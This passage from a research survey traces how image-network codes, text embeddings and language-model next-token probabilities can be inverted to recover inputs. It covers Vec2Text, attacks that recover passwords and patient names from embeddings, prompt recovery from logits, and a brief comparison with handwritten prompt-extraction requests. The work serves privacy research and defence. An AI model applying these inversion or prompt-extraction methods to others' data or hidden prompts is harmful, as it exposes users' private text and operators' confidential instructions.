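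To check that the generated images matched the target code, they encoded each one and ranked 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, including the original, by how close their codes were to the result. A rank of 1 means the original was closest. Its average rank was 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. They suggest that training on labels gives many photographs of a class nearly the same code, so a small error can change which photograph is closest. For DINO and SimCLR, the generated images' codes were also closer to the target than the code of any training image. Nash and colleagues' samples from a fully connected layer had failed this test.

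### The backbone and the projector

Training methods like SimCLR usually add a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the backbone. The training loss compares the projector's outputs, but after training, researchers discard the projector and use the backbone's output because it works better. In the comparison by Bordes and colleagues, simple classifiers trained on the projector's output were 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than those trained on the backbone's.

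Bordes and colleagues trained separate generators for backbone and projector codes. Images generated from a single backbone code varied little, and even an animal's pose and size stayed the same. Images generated from the projector's code for the same photograph varied much more and kept only the photograph's general content. The generators share a design and training data, so the difference probably comes from the codes.

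They also altered a photograph and checked whether the generated images changed with it. Images generated from the backbone's code reflected changes in the object's size, the background colours, and whether the picture was in colour or greyscale, but not a vertical shift. Images generated from the projector's code still reflected changes in size to some extent, but mostly did not reflect the loss of colour or the change of background colours.

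The backbones of these encoders are mostly not invariant to the changes applied in training, though many researchers had assumed that the encoders were. The loss requires invariance only of the projector's output, so the projector can remove colour information that the backbone keeps. Bordes and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but a code that changes with a known alteration to the image, as with the recoloured apple, is stronger evidence than one good reconstruction.

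The network trained on labels kept less of the background and the object's style than the networks trained without labels. It was also more sensitive to adversarial changes. After a slight adversarial change to a photograph of a dog, images generated from this network's code for the photograph showed a lion. Images generated from the codes of two label-free methods, SimCLR and SwAV, still showed dogs until the change was large enough for a person to see.

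When Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions of rotated animals failed, they had to leave open whether the encoder or the generator was at fault. Bordes and colleagues addressed this question in a different case. Their generator, trained on ImageNet, did poorly on street-scene segmentation masks, which show each kind of object as a flat patch of colour. They kept the same DINO encoder, which had learned only from ImageNet, and trained a new generator on the masks. Its reconstructions almost matched the originals, so the encoder's code had distinguished the masks well enough and the failure came from the first generator.

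### Comparing training objectives

If the training objective determines what an encoder keeps, two encoders that differ only in their objective should give different reconstructions. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested this with SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learns only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, to match its own codes for different views of an image, and to predict hidden parts of the image. The researchers trained a decoder for each encoder on about 115,000 photographs and compared the results at four image resolutions.

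SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at every resolution. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that encoders trained on image-centred tasks retain more information about the image. The two encoders also learned from different parts of the same web collection, English-only for SigLIP and multilingual for SigLIP2, but the difference in training tasks is the more likely cause.

The meaning of "better" is less clear here. The paper measured quality by encoding the original and the reconstruction with CLIP or SigLIP2 and comparing the two codes, which rewards matching the content more than matching each pixel. Using SigLIP2 to score reconstructions from its own features is also questionable, although scoring with CLIP ranked the two encoders the same way. The differences are highly statistically significant, but with 1,000 or more images, even small differences can easily be significant.

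A wider comparison included CLIP, DINOv2 and several other encoders. Encoders that take larger input images generally gave better reconstructions, including one designed to outline objects in 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images. Because the encoders differed in resolution as well as in training, this ranking is weaker evidence about training objectives.

### Colour changes as matrices

The single matrix that swaps red and blue in these reconstructions has a structure similar to that of the swap itself. In an image, exchanging red and blue leaves their sum unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix to the features of 1,024 images and their swapped versions, and found that it leaves some directions in feature space almost unchanged and reverses nearly all the others. This held even when they fitted an arbitrary matrix, without requiring that applying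 it twice restore the original features.

They also fitted a matrix to a change that is not its own inverse, reducing the blue in an image to 90% of its value. Repeating this 12 times leaves 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the blue. A matrix that imitates the change should therefore leave some directions unchanged and shrink the rest, and the fitted matrix did. When they applied it repeatedly to the features, the blue in the reconstruction faded step by step.

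A third matrix turned the features of greyscale images into those of colour images. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours vary little, so even a single matrix can act as a prior that supplies the usual colours, as the decoders for HOG did. The red-blue swap is better evidence that the features encode colour, because it also produces colours that are unusual for the object.

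### A decoder for a frozen encoder

By 2025, researchers were also using inversion to build image generators. Many generators run a diffusion model on an autoencoder's compressed codes instead of on pixels, then decode the new codes into images. The usual autoencoder is Stable Diffusion's SD-VAE, which compresses a 256 × 256 image to 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced this autoencoder's encoder with a frozen general-purpose one and trained only a decoder, calling the combination a representation autoencoder. Many researchers had expected such encoders to be unsuitable because they capture what is in an image but discard details such as texture. The decoder is a vision transformer that turns each token from the encoder's last layer back into a patch of pixels. Its loss adds the absolute pixel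 error, the perceptual distance LPIPS and an adversarial term, much like the loss Dosovitskiy and Brox used in 2016.

The table gives their main results for ImageNet. Lower rFID (reconstruction FID) is better. The last column shows how well a linear classifier identifies the object from the same code.

| Encoder | rFID | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
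| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |

All three frozen encoders have a better rFID than SD-VAE, which was trained specifically to reconstruct images. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the common belief was mistaken. MAE has the largest advantage over SD-VAE, but this is the least surprising result because an MAE learns by predicting pixels. The results for DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are a more direct test of the belief, and their advantage is much smaller.

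The size of the encoder had little effect on rFID, which was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52 for the small, medium and large versions of DINOv2. A larger decoder lowered it from 0.58 to 0.49. As with AlexNet, some of the information that seemed to be lost was still in the features, but the decoder had failed to recover it.

### Why a good rFID does not mean a faithful image

FID stands for Fréchet inception distance. It compares two collections of images using features from an Inception classifier. For each collection, one computes the average feature vector, m, and the covariance matrix, S, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

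FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. For generated pictures, the collections are generated images and real photographs. For rFID, they are the reconstructions and the originals.

The rFID formula does not pair each reconstruction with its original. Suppose there is only one feature, and two photographs have the values 1 and 3. If their reconstructions have the values 3 and 1, both collections have the same average and spread, so the rFID is 0 even though each reconstruction matches the wrong photograph. More generally, a decoder that returned the photographs in shuffled order would get a perfect score. Real decoders do not do this, but they can replace a detail with another that is equally common, and such errors barely change the rFID.

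Measuring fidelity to each image requires a paired measure such as PSNR, which rises as the squared pixel error falls. In *DecQ*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SD-VAE with a DINOv2 representation autoencoder on both rFID and PSNR. The rFIDs were close, at 0.61 for SD-VAE and 0.69 for the representation autoencoder. (The 0.69 is higher than Zheng and colleagues' 0.49, partly because decoders meant for generation train on noisy codes.) The PSNRs were 26.90 and 19.13 decibels, so the representation autoencoder's squared error was about six times as large, even though its code has 48 times as many numbers as SD-VAE's.

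PSNR favours blur, like any measure of pixel error, but some of the errors are real and visible in the pictures. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the representation autoencoder changes background colours, garbles written text and alters fine textures. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a representation autoencoder turning a grey Christmas hat red. The red hat is realistic, and Christmas hats are usually red, so the decoder probably filled in a typical colour because the code did not specify the original clearly enough.

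Zheng and colleagues showed that a frozen encoder's last layer is enough to produce a realistic image with the right content, but not that the layer preserves the details of each photograph.

### Recovering the detail from earlier layers

Representation autoencoders originally used only the encoder's last layer. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, added the last K layers together instead. If z₁ to z_L are the token grids from an encoder's L layers, the new code is

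x = z_(L−K+1) + … + z_L

It has the same size as before, and the encoder stays frozen. With DINOv3-L, which has 24 layers, reconstruction improved steadily as K grew. At K = 23, which includes every layer but the first, the rFID was 0.18 and the PSNR was 27.03 decibels, compared with 0.60 and 18.93 decibels for the standard representation autoencoder.

Images can be reconstructed from a sum of 23 layers. The layers need not cancel each other out, because each token has 1,024 numbers, which leaves room for the layers to vary in largely different directions. Combining the layers with a fixed random matrix gave almost the same reconstruction quality as adding them.

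Singh and colleagues conclude that frozen encoders contain low-level detail. This is true of the encoder as a whole, but the experiment does not show that the last layer has that detail, because the sum includes layers close to the pixels, where nobody doubted it was present.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with far less added information. They gave the decoder eight extra vectors, which small trained modules fill with information from DINOv2's intermediate layers. This raised the PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 decibels. When they compared layers, using the first four gave 23.47 decibels and using the last four gave 20.72.

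Shi and colleagues compared layers most directly, by training decoders of the same size (89 million parameters) on two layers of DINOv3-L. The table shows their results beside the others.

| Encoder | Code | PSNR | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | Layer 7 | 30.25 dB | Shi and colleagues |
| DINOv3-L | Layer 23 (last) | 19.87 dB | Shi and colleagues |
| DINOv3-L | Sum of the last 23 layers | 27.03 dB | Singh and colleagues |
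| DINOv2-B | Last layer | 19.13 dB | Wang and colleagues |
| DINOv2-B | Last layer and eight extra vectors | 22.76 dB | Wang and colleagues |
| SD-VAE | Its own code | 26.90 dB | Wang and colleagues |

Shi and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 23 is the 24th. The squared error from the last layer is about 11 times that from layer 7, even though they had compressed the layer 7 features from 1,024 channels to 128, leaving 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as the image has. They trained the projection that compressed the features together with the decoder, which probably helped preserve the information useful for reconstruction.

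### Global information in four extra tokens

Certain versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 output four extra tokens, called registers, which do not belong to any patch. Decoders usually ignore them, but they contain some of the information that the patch tokens lack. Registers were added to give the transformer somewhere to process information about the whole image. Without them, this processing left artefacts in the patch tokens.

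Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder on the four registers alone. Its pictures recover some of the original's colours and textures but lose much of the information about objects and layout, so the registers hold a summary of how the scene looks.

They then gave a decoder both the registers and the patch tokens. With DINOv2, the rFID fell from 0.521 to 0.472 and the PSNR rose from 19.49 to 19.73 decibels. The gains with DINOv3 were similar. On Places365, a set of place photographs, adding the registers lowered DINOv2's rFID by 44%, while the PSNR gain was at most 0.4 decibels. The two measures can evidently differ on how large an improvement is, as well as on which method is better.

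To see what the decoder takes from the registers, Drexlin and colleagues changed the colours of an image, encoded it again, and combined the new registers with the original image's patch tokens. The reconstruction's average colour moved about halfway towards that of the altered image. They also gradually replaced the registers with those of a different photograph. In 19 of 20 cases, the reconstruction's brightness ended up closer to that of the other photograph's reconstruction.

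This shows that the decoder relies on the registers for colour when it has them. The patch tokens may contain the same information, and the registers may just make it easier to read. In a linear test, the average of the patch tokens alone predicted much of the variation in an image's average colour (an R² of 0.735, where 1 is perfect), and adding the registers raised this to 0.820.

### Comparison with AlexNet

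In vision transformers, as in AlexNet, fine detail fades with depth while the content remains. But AlexNet's reconstructions worsen sharply at the first fully connected layer, where the grid of positions disappears. A vision transformer keeps its grid through the last layer, so reconstructions from that layer have the right layout even when the colours are wrong.

Shi and colleagues also measured the loss without generating any pictures, which avoids the image prior. They used a linear map to predict the features of one DINOv3-L layer from those of another. About 0.6% of the variance in the first block could not be predicted from the next layer, compared with 15% to 22% in the last blocks. The last layer predicted 57% of the variance in layer 7, while the image's class alone predicted 4%. A linear map gives only a lower bound, so the last layer may determine more of layer 7. Between layer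 7 and the last layer, the accuracy of a simple classifier rose from 23% to 78%. The network loses detail fastest in its later layers, well after the layers from which an image is still easy to recover.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had separated the effect of AlexNet's architecture from that of its training by training the same architecture as an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test when they let DINOv2's weights change to improve reconstruction. The PSNR rose from 19.61 to 33.83 decibels, so the architecture can carry far more of the image than the usual training preserves in a decodable form. As with AlexNet, part of the gain may come from the encoder and decoder adapting to each other. Changing the weights also made the codes much harder for a diffusion model to generate, and the FID of newly generated images rose from 6 to 58.

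But recognising objects does not seem to require this loss of detail. When Singh and colleagues added the features from 23 layers together, a linear classifier was right 85.24% of the time, compared with 85.39% for the last layer alone. Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead tried to remove detail, to protect privacy. In *TrustCLIP*, they placed a small network after a frozen CLIP encoder and trained it to keep classification accurate while making a diffusion model's reconstructions as poor as possible. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original. Even after they retrained the diffusion model on the altered features, its reconstructions were 2.5 times as far from the original images as before, on a measure of perceptual similarity.

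Athanasiou and colleagues argue that their network reduces the information available to any reconstruction method, but the experiment does not establish that. Their network adds a learned correction to each token, and a step of this kind can be reversible, as the blocks of i-RevNet are. The altered features could still contain the details in a form that this diffusion model cannot decode.

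## 2020 to 2026: from recovering images to recovering text

A text encoder turns a passage into an embedding, a single vector of several hundred numbers or more, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. Search systems and chatbots use these vectors to find relevant documents. Many companies store the vectors with an outside provider without sending it the text. This protects the text only if nobody can invert the vectors to recover it. Most researchers who brought inversion to language therefore wanted to measure a privacy risk, whereas the image researchers had mostly wanted to understand networks.

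Researchers working on text inversion took their methods from the image work and cited it. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, cite the 2014 search and the 2015 decoder as the two approaches to inverting images, and tried a version of each on sentences. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, cite the same two lines of work as precedent. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Morris writes that the success with images made him wonder why inversion shouldn't work for text.

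### Recovering the words without their order

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover which words a sentence contains, but not their order. Their first method is essentially Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, but with text it can't follow the gradient directly, because a pixel's brightness can change slightly while a word can only be replaced with another word. Trying every possible sentence is also infeasible, because the number of sentences grows exponentially with length.

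They got around this by blending words. A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each word, and it can process an average of several such vectors just as well. For each position in the sentence, the search keeps a score zⱼ for every word j in the vocabulary and gives the encoder the vector

v = Σⱼ softmax(z/T)ⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the vector of word j and T is 0.05. Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "tree", with scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0. Dividing by T gives 2, 1 and 0, so the blend is 67% "cat", 24% "dog" and 9% "tree". No word has this vector, but gradient descent can now change the scores smoothly. When the search ends, it picks the highest-scoring word at each position.

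The table gives the results for 100,000 sentences from novels and other books. F1 combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of the sentence's words that were recovered, and a perfect score is 100.

| Encoder | Direct search, F1 | Linear map, then search, F1 | Trained predictor, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Three-layer transformer | 36 | 63 | 55 |
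| BERT (12 layers) | 1 | 50 | 60 |
| ALBERT (12 layers) | 3 | 62 | 74 |

The direct search found almost none of the words from BERT and ALBERT, the two deep encoders. Song and Raghunathan suggest that it may have found synonyms or related words instead. But as in the image experiments, the embeddings contained more than the search had recovered, including many of the original words. Song and Raghunathan trained a linear map from the final embedding to an estimate of the average of the sentence's word vectors at the bottom of the network. They then searched for a small set of words whose vectors add up to that estimate, and the F1 for BERT rose from 1 to 50.

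The trained predictor is the counterpart of the 2015 decoder. It needs only examples of sentences and their embeddings, not the encoder's weights, and it outputs one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already produced. For ALBERT, the F1 fell only from 74 to 72 when the predictor learned from Wikipedia instead of books, so its success did not depend much on which of the two collections it learned from. Some of the score probably comes from words like "the", which a predictor could often get right without the embedding.

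### Guess, re-embed, correct

A set of words doesn't show who did what to whom. Morris and colleagues wanted the whole text in order, and their method, Vec2Text, needs neither the encoder's weights nor its gradients. It only has to run the encoder on texts of its own, as any customer of a commercial encoder can. It measures how close two embeddings a and b are by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

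which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

Vec2Text begins with a decoder, a version of the language model T5 with about 235 million parameters. It was trained on 5 million Wikipedia passages to reconstruct each passage from its embedding. Each passage was 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or about 25 words. The decoder usually gets the topic and some of the words right. Because it has to output definite words even when it is uncertain, it writes fluent sentences with wrong details, whereas an image decoder trained on squared error blurs whatever it can't determine.

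Vec2Text then runs the encoder on this guess to get its embedding ê. A second network, the corrector, receives the target embedding e, the guess's embedding ê, the difference e − ê, and the text of the guess. Small networks turn each of the three vectors into 16 vectors of the size T5 uses for tokens, so for a 32-token guess the corrector reads 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors. It was trained on many of the decoder's guesses to output the true text. Its output is usually closer to the true text but still wrong, so Vec2Text embeds the new guess and corrects it again.

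One test sentence introduced Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had his name and country but the wrong birth date and town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second corrected the year and his profession and reached 0.99. The third lacked only a comma after the month, and the fourth was exact.

Vec2Text combines the trained decoder of 2015 with the feature matching of 2014. It starts from a decoder's output and then reduces the feature error, which the 2015 decoder did not use. The 2014 search reduced this error step by step with gradients, but in Vec2Text a trained network proposes each step. Morris calls this "learned optimization" in The Gradient.

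Vec2Text can also keep several guesses at once, called beam search, to avoid getting stuck on a bad one. With a beam of 8, it generates eight corrections for each of eight guesses, then keeps the 8 of these 64 whose embeddings are closest to the target. The table shows results for two encoders, the openly available GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. BLEU measures how many short word sequences match the original, and 100 is a perfect score.

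| Encoder | Length | Method | BLEU | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | Decoder alone | 31.9 | 0% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 1 round of correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 83.4 | 60.9% |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | Decoder alone | 17.0 | 0.6% |
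| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 55.0 | 8.0% |

The rate of exact recovery necessarily falls as texts get longer, because a single wrong token makes the match inexact. If errors were independent and accuracy per token stayed the same, a rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens would fall to about 28% at 81. The actual rate at 81 tokens is 8.0%, so individual tokens also become harder to recover in longer texts.

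An ada-002 embedding consists of 1,536 numbers of 32 bits each, or 49,152 bits in total. This is far more than the 81 × 15 = 1,215 bits that are enough to encode any sequence of 81 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. But many encoders average over all the tokens of a passage, so changing one word in a long passage probably changes the embedding only slightly, and the corrector may be unable to use such small differences.

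### What an exact match proves

Image researchers could rarely tell whether a plausible detail came from the code or from the decoder's prior. With text, an exact match can often settle this, because the chance of guessing 25 particular words is tiny unless the passage is very predictable. But T5 is a strong prior, and it can supply grammar, common phrases and well-known facts without using the embedding.

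To test how much the embedding contributes, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never received the embeddings of its own guesses. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector in the same experiment. When they replaced the decoder's first guess with random tokens, the exact recovery rate after 20 rounds was 50.0%, compared with 51.6% from the usual starting point. Exact recovery therefore depends mostly on comparing embeddings.

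Names are harder to guess than ordinary prose. In a set of hospital notes with invented names inserted, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names, compared with 11% for the decoder alone. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly and garbled some of the medical details.

Passwords are even harder for a language model to guess. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, embedded passwords from a 2015 leak. The inverter for ada-002, which had no special training on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The easy ones are often a name and two digits, which a language model could partly guess, but some of the medium ones contain strings of random letters. The GTR-base inverter recovered none, and the researchers don't know why.

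An attacker can check a guess without having the original text. If no two texts share an embedding, a guess whose embedding exactly equals the target embedding must be correct. A matching code was much weaker evidence in the image experiments, where searches kept finding unnatural pictures whose codes were close to a photograph's. Morris and colleagues rarely recovered a text that shared little wording with the original but had an embedding with high cosine similarity to the original's.

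However, earlier researchers had constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. Vec2Text would seldom come across such texts, because its guesses come from a model trained on ordinary writing. Feather and colleagues found unrecognisable metamers in image networks by searching all possible images without a prior, and the collision-free results for text don't come from a comparable search. (A proof that language models are injective, which the next section discusses, rules out only exact collisions.)

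*InversionView* (2024) applies the older idea of studying a whole set of pre-images to language models. It searches for all the inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of a given activation. The features these inputs share indicate what the activation encodes. If they all have John as the subject of the sentence and differ in everything else, the activation encodes the subject. A decoder trained to reproduce the original input proposes these inputs. Because of that training, ordinary sampling usually misses part of the set, which could make the activation look more specific than it is.

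### How well the results hold up

Seputis and colleagues reran the main experiments with the inverters that Morris and colleagues had released. Exact recovery was 94.0% for GTR-base at 32 tokens and 8.1% for ada-002 at 81 tokens, close to the original 92.0% and 8.0%. They couldn't reproduce the 60.9% for ada-002 at 32 tokens because the inverter trained for that length was never released. The released ada-002 inverter, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages. An inverter can evidently fail on a text because of its length, even when the embedding contains enough information to recover the text.

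Several results were lower than the original ones on kinds of text the inverters had not been trained on. For a collection of biomedical articles, BLEU was 8.6 instead of 22.8. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used other versions of the inverter, and note that some of those experiments had as few as 90 test passages.

Seputis and colleagues also confirmed that small changes to an embedding make Vec2Text much less accurate. Morris and colleagues had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in GTR-base embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2%, while BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues got a similar effect by rounding each number to 8 bits. On one dataset, BLEU dropped from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality did not change.

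Neither result shows that the embedding has lost the text. A vector of 768 numbers still holds 6,144 bits after each number is rounded to 8 bits, and 32 tokens need about 480. The noise is also less destructive than it seems. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and a wrong guess has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the true text. Without noise, the true text scores 0.01 higher than the guess. Noise of this size typically changes that gap by about 0.0014, so the true text would still score higher if the search proposed it. But the corrector was trained on clean embeddings and may propose poor corrections when given noisy ones.

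Morris and colleagues had noted that training with noise might make Vec2Text more resistant to noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) takes this approach by training one network to remove the noise from an embedding, then training the decoder and corrector on the cleaned embeddings. A defence tested only against an inverter that wasn't trained to handle it may therefore protect much less than it appears to.

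The newest tests cover current commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it for GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

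| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes used only five rounds of correction and no beam search, and even the older GTR-base scored only 6% to 15%. Their inverters had also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, which may have lowered their scores as it did for the ada-002 inverter.

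The differences between rows are hard to interpret because the prior may help more with some kinds of text than with others. Many health questions, for example, begin with the same few phrases, such as those used to ask about a disease's symptoms. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run the inverter on shuffled embeddings or without any embedding, so they can't separate the prior's contribution from the embedding's. The shuffling control had earlier exposed spurious reconstructions from brain recordings.

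Vec2Text needs millions of examples and days of training for each new encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods that avoid most of this. In ALGEN (2025), the attacker trains a text generator once, for their own encoder, and then learns a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into that encoder's format. Learning this matrix takes far fewer examples than training an inverter. Zero2Text (2026) uses a ready-made language model to propose sentences, so it doesn't need to train an inverter. A linear map, updated during the search, predicts how close the sentences' embeddings would be to the target. Both methods still have to query the victim's encoder, so an attacker with neither access to it nor leaked pairs of texts and embeddings could not use them.

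### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the prompt from these probabilities alone. They reasoned that since an image classifier's probabilities retain so much visual detail, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had found, a language model's might retain the prompt.

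They first tested whether distant words affect the next-token probabilities. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word near the beginning with a synonym and compared the probabilities with the originals. When the replaced word was far back, the most likely tokens kept almost the same probabilities. But many of the 32,000 values still differed slightly, so the probabilities of unlikely tokens held some information about the original word.

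They took the logarithm of each probability, cut the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, and trained T5 on about 2.3 million instructions to write the prompt from these pieces. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this inverter recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 59. For the chat version, it recovered 23.4% exactly. A similar inverter given the chat model's written answer instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly.

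On the base model, the best of 20 handwritten requests to reveal the prompt worked 36.5% of the time, more often than inverting the probabilities did. On the chat model, none of these requests revealed a prompt exactly.

Some of the errors show the influence of the prior. One prompt was a question about the Nobel Prize that gave 1937 as the publication year of John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter kept the form of the question but replaced the details with a consistent set of wrong ones: J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, 1951 and the Pulitzer Prize. The year is correct for Salinger's book, so it must have come from what T5 had learned about novels and not from the prompt.

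Morris and colleagues found that prompts were about equally recoverable from the final outputs of small and large versions of GPT-2, an earlier language model. They contrast this with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that deeper layers are harder to invert. The contrast needs some care, because the image experiments compared successive layers of one network rather than the outputs of different models. A large language model could lose more detail from layer to layer in its middle and still give outputs as informative as a small one's.

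They also repeated the test of keeping only some of the outputs. For AlexNet, the 995 smaller logits had mattered much more than the top five. For Llama 2, the likelier tokens were more useful than an equal number of unlikely ones, but reconstruction remained poor until the inverter had nearly all 32,000 probabilities, so the information seems to be spread thinly across them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that a small part of the list is enough. A language model computes its logits from a much shorter internal vector h, by multiplying h with a fixed vector wᵢ for each token i. The softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit when it produces log-probabilities, so the constant cancels in the difference between any two of them:

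log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vectors of four tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The logits are then 2, 1, 0 and 3. The log-probabilities of the first two tokens exceed that of the third by 2 and 1, which are the numbers in h, and h determines the fourth token's log-probability. In general, if h has D numbers, D + 1 suitable probabilities contain as much information about the prompt as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probabilities of about 4,600 of the 100,277 tokens are enough.

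Nazir and colleagues used a random set of slightly more than D tokens and trained an inverter on the compressed vector. It recovered 27.0% of Llama 2's prompts exactly, about the same as the inverter that read all 32,000 probabilities. The earlier test had therefore measured how much its inverter relied on a complete list rather than where the information was. That test's inverter, like the AlexNet decoder, had trained only on complete lists.

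Compression also made it practical to use the probabilities from many successive tokens of the model's answer. With 64 tokens, exact recovery rose to 51.1% for Llama 2 Chat, and on a set of programming prompts it reached 60.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, with 32.6% exact recovery from 32 tokens. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained more thoroughly in safety and following instructions. Part of the gain from longer answers may come from words of the prompt repeated in them, so these higher rates don't measure what a single list of probabilities contains.

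## Whether recoverable information is information the network uses

A reconstruction can support at least four claims about a network, and researchers sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The weakest is that different inputs have different codes. A stronger claim is that some method can recover the input from its code in a reasonable time. A third is that recovery still works when the code is noisy. The fourth is that the network's later layers use the recovered information to produce their output.

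Multiplication shows how these claims differ. Suppose the input is a pair of prime numbers, the smaller one first, and the code is their product, so that (3, 5) has the code 15. No two pairs share a code, because a number can be split into primes in only one way. Yet there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover two primes of several hundred digits each from their product. Even with small primes, an error of 1 can change the code from 15 to 14, which is the code of (2, 7). And if the next layer outputs only whether the code is even, the only information it uses about the input is whether one of the primes is 2.

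Even when information is easy to recover, the network may not use it. In the fully invertible RevNet, Jacobsen and colleagues could identify a handwritten digit from the part of the code that the network's classifier did not use.

### A proof that different prompts have different codes

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the weakest claim for the kind of transformer used in GPT-2 and Llama. Such a model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each position of the prompt from only the tokens up to that position. They showed that any two different prompts have different hidden states at their last position, with probability one over the model's random starting weights.

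The proof fixes two prompts and varies the weights, θ. Let d(θ) be the squared distance between the two prompts' last hidden states. If every operation in the model is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point, then d is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random θ has probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which d is not zero. If the prompts first differ at an early position, for example, they make one attention head copy the token at that position into the last state.

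Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and encodes two prompts as θ and θ². The two codes are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, which almost never happens when θ is a random real number. The argument fails for ReLU, since max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ) are both zero for every negative θ. The theorem therefore requires smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. It also requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution.

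Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1, doesn't move the weights into the thin set. Each step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with none. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

The proof doesn't rule out differences too small for a computer to register, so the researchers compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as two states within a millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model,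 and again found no collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the information is still there. This follows from their proof if "information" means only that different inputs get different codes. But the proof also covers an untrained model with random weights, so it can't show that a trained model uses the differences its hidden states preserve.

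### Recovering the prompt in practice

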